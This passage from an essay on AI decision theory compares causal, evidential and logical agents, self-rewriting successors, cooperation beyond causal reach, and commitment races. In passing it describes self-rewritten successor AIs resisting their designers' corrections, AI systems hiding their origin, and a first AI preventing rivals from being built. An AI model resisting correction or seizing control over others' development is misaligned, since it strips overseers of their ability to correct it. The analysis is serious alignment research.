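Her reply works best if causal agents are uncommon. Suppose a fraction c of the agents an LDT agent meets are successors of causal agents, the rest are stubborn for other reasons, and it can't tell stubborn agents apart. If its policy is to always hold out, causal agents build yielding successors and it gets $9.99 from each, but nothing from the others. If it settles with stubborn agents, it gets $5 from everyone. Holding out earns more only if 9.99c is greater than 5, which requires slightly more than half of the agents to be successors of causal agents.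 An AI system may also find it difficult to hide its origin if its developers kept records of how they made it.

A causal agent can even do better than the others when no agent can read another's code. Yudkowsky's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (2016) discusses an example of Wei Dai's in which 99 LDT agents and one causal agent play prisoner's dilemmas. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone to avoid defecting against each other, so the causal agent can defect against all of them. If each pair plays once with the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's example, each LDT agent gets 98 × 2 = 196 and the causal agent gets 99 × 3 = 297. If all hundred agents were causal, they would get 99 each.

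Cohen's last reply was that the first unbounded AI system would prevent anyone from building a rival. He added that even a limited system would have to do this to meet his standard for securing the future, so a better decision theory would bring no further gain. He admitted that relying on this reply would concede a lot. In it, he denies that the causal agent will ever meet an LDT agent, without disputing any of the five steps. The reply depends on one system getting far enough ahead to control what everyone else builds, and it doesn't cover agents that already exist beyond that system's reach.

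Yudkowsky allowed that developers could plausibly use a causal agent for a limited task. The agent would have to think only about things close by in space, time and probability, lack general superintelligence, and be unable to modify itself freely. He still wanted developers to understand LDT first, so they would know which restrictions the agent needed. He compared this to choosing between two sorting methods, mergesort and quicksort. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose mergesort because quicksort was too hard to understand.

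### Cooperation beyond causal reach

Some agents may be too far away to ever exchange signals with us. They can't bargain with a causal agent or threaten it, but their choices may still be correlated with its own. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents who think alike can gain by taking each other's values into account, even if they never interact.

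He begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason in similar ways each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A causal agent defects, because defecting causes it to gain $5 whatever the others do.

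Let d be the amount by which one player's cooperation raises the probability that each other player cooperates. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth 19 × $2 × d and costs $5, so the player should cooperate if d is greater than about 13%. With a million other players, d would only have to be greater than 0.00025%.

Oesterheld doubts that such reasoning matters much between people on Earth, who are relatively few and can usually cooperate in ordinary ways. But the universe probably extends far beyond the part we can observe, and he thinks it probably contains enough agents for even weak correlations to add up.

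An agent can benefit distant agents by doing things in its own part of the universe that they would value. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering a bit more, for a gain of 1 by its own values, or create a flourishing society, for a gain of 100 by the values of others. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art and interesting things may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little that it values. If there is one such counterpart, and it could provide a gain of 100 in return, the first agent should create the flourishing society if d is more than 1%, provided it also cares about suffering in places it will never see.

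Son of CDT does not cooperate with agents that its parent's rewrite could not affect, however early the rewrite happened, because the causal formula counts helping them as a loss with no benefit. Oesterheld notes a partial exception under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches, so near-copies of the agent keep arising after the rewrite. Because the rewrite helps cause what these copies do, even a causal agent has a reason to commit to cooperating with them.

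Son of EDT may pursue the cooperation more widely. If Finnveden is right, it will try to benefit the distant agents that its parent was correlated with when the parent chose its successor. Those correlations can be destroyed if the parent learns too much before then. Oesterheld gives the example of a postal worker who reads the players' postcards in Hofstadter's game. The worker, whose predictions are almost perfect, tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect, and offers the card back. An evidential player now expects the same number of cooperators whatever it does, so it defects. The other players hear similar predictions and defect for the same reason. If they had all committed to cooperating before they spoke to the worker, they could have kept their $38. An evidential AI system could similarly lose its reason to cooperate if it learned in detail how distant civilisations behave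 before rewriting itself.

By CDT's standard, a successor loses nothing by ignoring distant agents. Ignoring them does matter to people who think EDT or LDT may be correct, and can matter even if they think this is unlikely. Suppose someone is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, can compare the amounts at stake under each, and plays Hofstadter's game with a million others at a d of 1%. Cooperating is worth $20,000 − $5 = $19,995 under EDT and −$5 under CDT, so its weighted value is 0.01 × $19,995 − 0.99 × $5 = $195. Oesterheld suggests that ensuring advanced AI systems use the right decision theory could be among the most effective projects for altruists.

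In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that these ideas should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably superintelligences too. He outlines a model of decision-making in which agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. That would remove most of the gains from trade, because agents with the same values are already pursuing the same things. If d in the example about suffering were 0.1%, the agent would gain only 0.1 by helping and would still lose 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on this kind of cooperation, does not currently treat it as a priority, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

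### Trusting an agent's choice of successor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that we may not need to know in advance what an agent's successor would do. He suggested that if we trust the agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. He saw no more need to reason about the successor than about the agent's other choices.

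Christiano was replying to Garrabrant, who had complained that successors are opaque. To find out what son of X does, one has to work out what X would turn itself into, then predict the behaviour of an agent one understands much less well than X. Garrabrant added that if we had a good reason to like son of X, we would probably not call it "son of X". Christiano agreed that people should study X itself, but didn't see why this made X a bad agent to build.

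He is right that rewriting need not introduce a new mistake. For example, if a causal agent is wrong to decline the patch in Retro Blackmail, the mistake comes from CDT, and the agent would go on making similar mistakes if it never rewrote itself. But people usually trust an agent only with certain kinds of decision. They might trust a causal agent to run a power station and distrust it whenever someone has predicted its choices, and the successor it chooses will determine what happens in both situations.

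The choice of successor is also harder to correct. If an agent makes a bad decision about the power station, its designers may be able to change its code before it makes another. But a successor built to preserve its parent's standard has a reason to resist such changes. The designers may therefore have to understand the successor before it is built, so its opacity matters in practice.

Christiano granted that starting with a poor decision theory, or with a prior that already takes too much into account, would do some harm. But he considered this much less pressing than other problems, such as making sure that an AI system's search for plans and its learning from limited data serve its developers' purposes. He thought those problems were far more likely to kill us by default, and that researchers could work on them without progress on decision theory. He also thought there was a reasonable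 chance that better ways of building AI systems for limited tasks would make the decision-theoretic problems obsolete. Cohen similarly concluded from his own argument that researchers should move from decision theory to problems such as giving AI systems goals that refer to the outside world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about limited systems than about ambitious ones. Both can accept a causal agent that does a narrow task under supervision. The Ultimatum Game argument concerns a causal agent that is free to rewrite itself and has to bargain with equals. Christiano's ranking seems reasonable as long as developers can avoid building such an agent, but it becomes less convincing if competition pushes them to let their systems rewrite themselves early.

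### The incentive to commit first

Such competition could lead builders to cut their systems' thinking short so that the systems can commit first, as Wei Dai warned. Suppose two builders' systems will later divide $10. If only one commits early, it gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both wait, they get $5 each, and if both commit early, they make incompatible demands and get nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival waits. Committing early is worth 9p dollars on average, while waiting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 dollars. Committing early is therefore better if the rival is more than 20% likely to wait. If each builder has its system commit early with a probability of 80%, neither can gain by changing its plan. Each then expects $1.80, although each would get $5 if both waited.

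Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the incentive more generally. He considers agents that judge acts only by expected consequences, even when someone's bad behaviour created the choice they face. Such agents will threaten others if they expect it to work, and give in to credible threats themselves. The one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, and the other learns about its commitment before making one. This can be true even of the agent that commits later in time.

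In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different definitions of a fair bargain, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could make this mistake, because each has an incentive to commit before the others, although all would benefit from thinking longer. He also thinks that AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, by editing their code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

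LDT doesn't obviously prevent such races. An LDT agent can exploit a causal opponent, but two LDT agents could each demand $9.99 from the other. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution to this case, and suggests an informal one. A Responder that considers $5 fair should accept any offer of at least $5 and refuse lower offers just often enough that the Proposer gains nothing by making them. The table compares one version of this rule with how often people accepted each offer in an experiment he cites.

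| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average gain | Yudkowsky's rule accepts | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

The rule greatly reduces what agents lose from small disagreements about fairness. Suppose a Proposer sincerely thinks its fair share is $5.50, and the Responder thinks it is $5. If the Responder always refused offers it considered unfair, both would get nothing. Under the rule, the Responder accepts about 91% of the time, so the Proposer averages slightly less than $5 and the Responder about $4.10. An agent also can't get around the rule by making its demand earlier, because the Responder refuses just as often no matter when the demand was made.

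Yudkowsky has since argued that only agents that act foolishly when they meet a committed opponent will get into commitment races. He finds it suspicious that an agent should win by thinking less than its opponent. Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less confident. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory, and he thinks the solution might even be for everyone to race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he had no way to derive a solution from first principles.

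Another participant in their discussion pointed out that an agent might refuse to compromise even with opponents that punish unfair demands. It could have committed to this because it expected most opponents to give in, and then stuck to it to keep its bargaining power. Yudkowsky's rule would keep such an agent from profiting, but both sides would still lose whatever value the refusals destroyed.

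Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could keep learning without thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to, until it had found a good way to bargain. This would let it postpone the rewrite without learning the facts most likely to weaken its bargaining position. For a causal agent, however, waiting has another drawback, because its successor will treat any scan made before the rewrite as settled.
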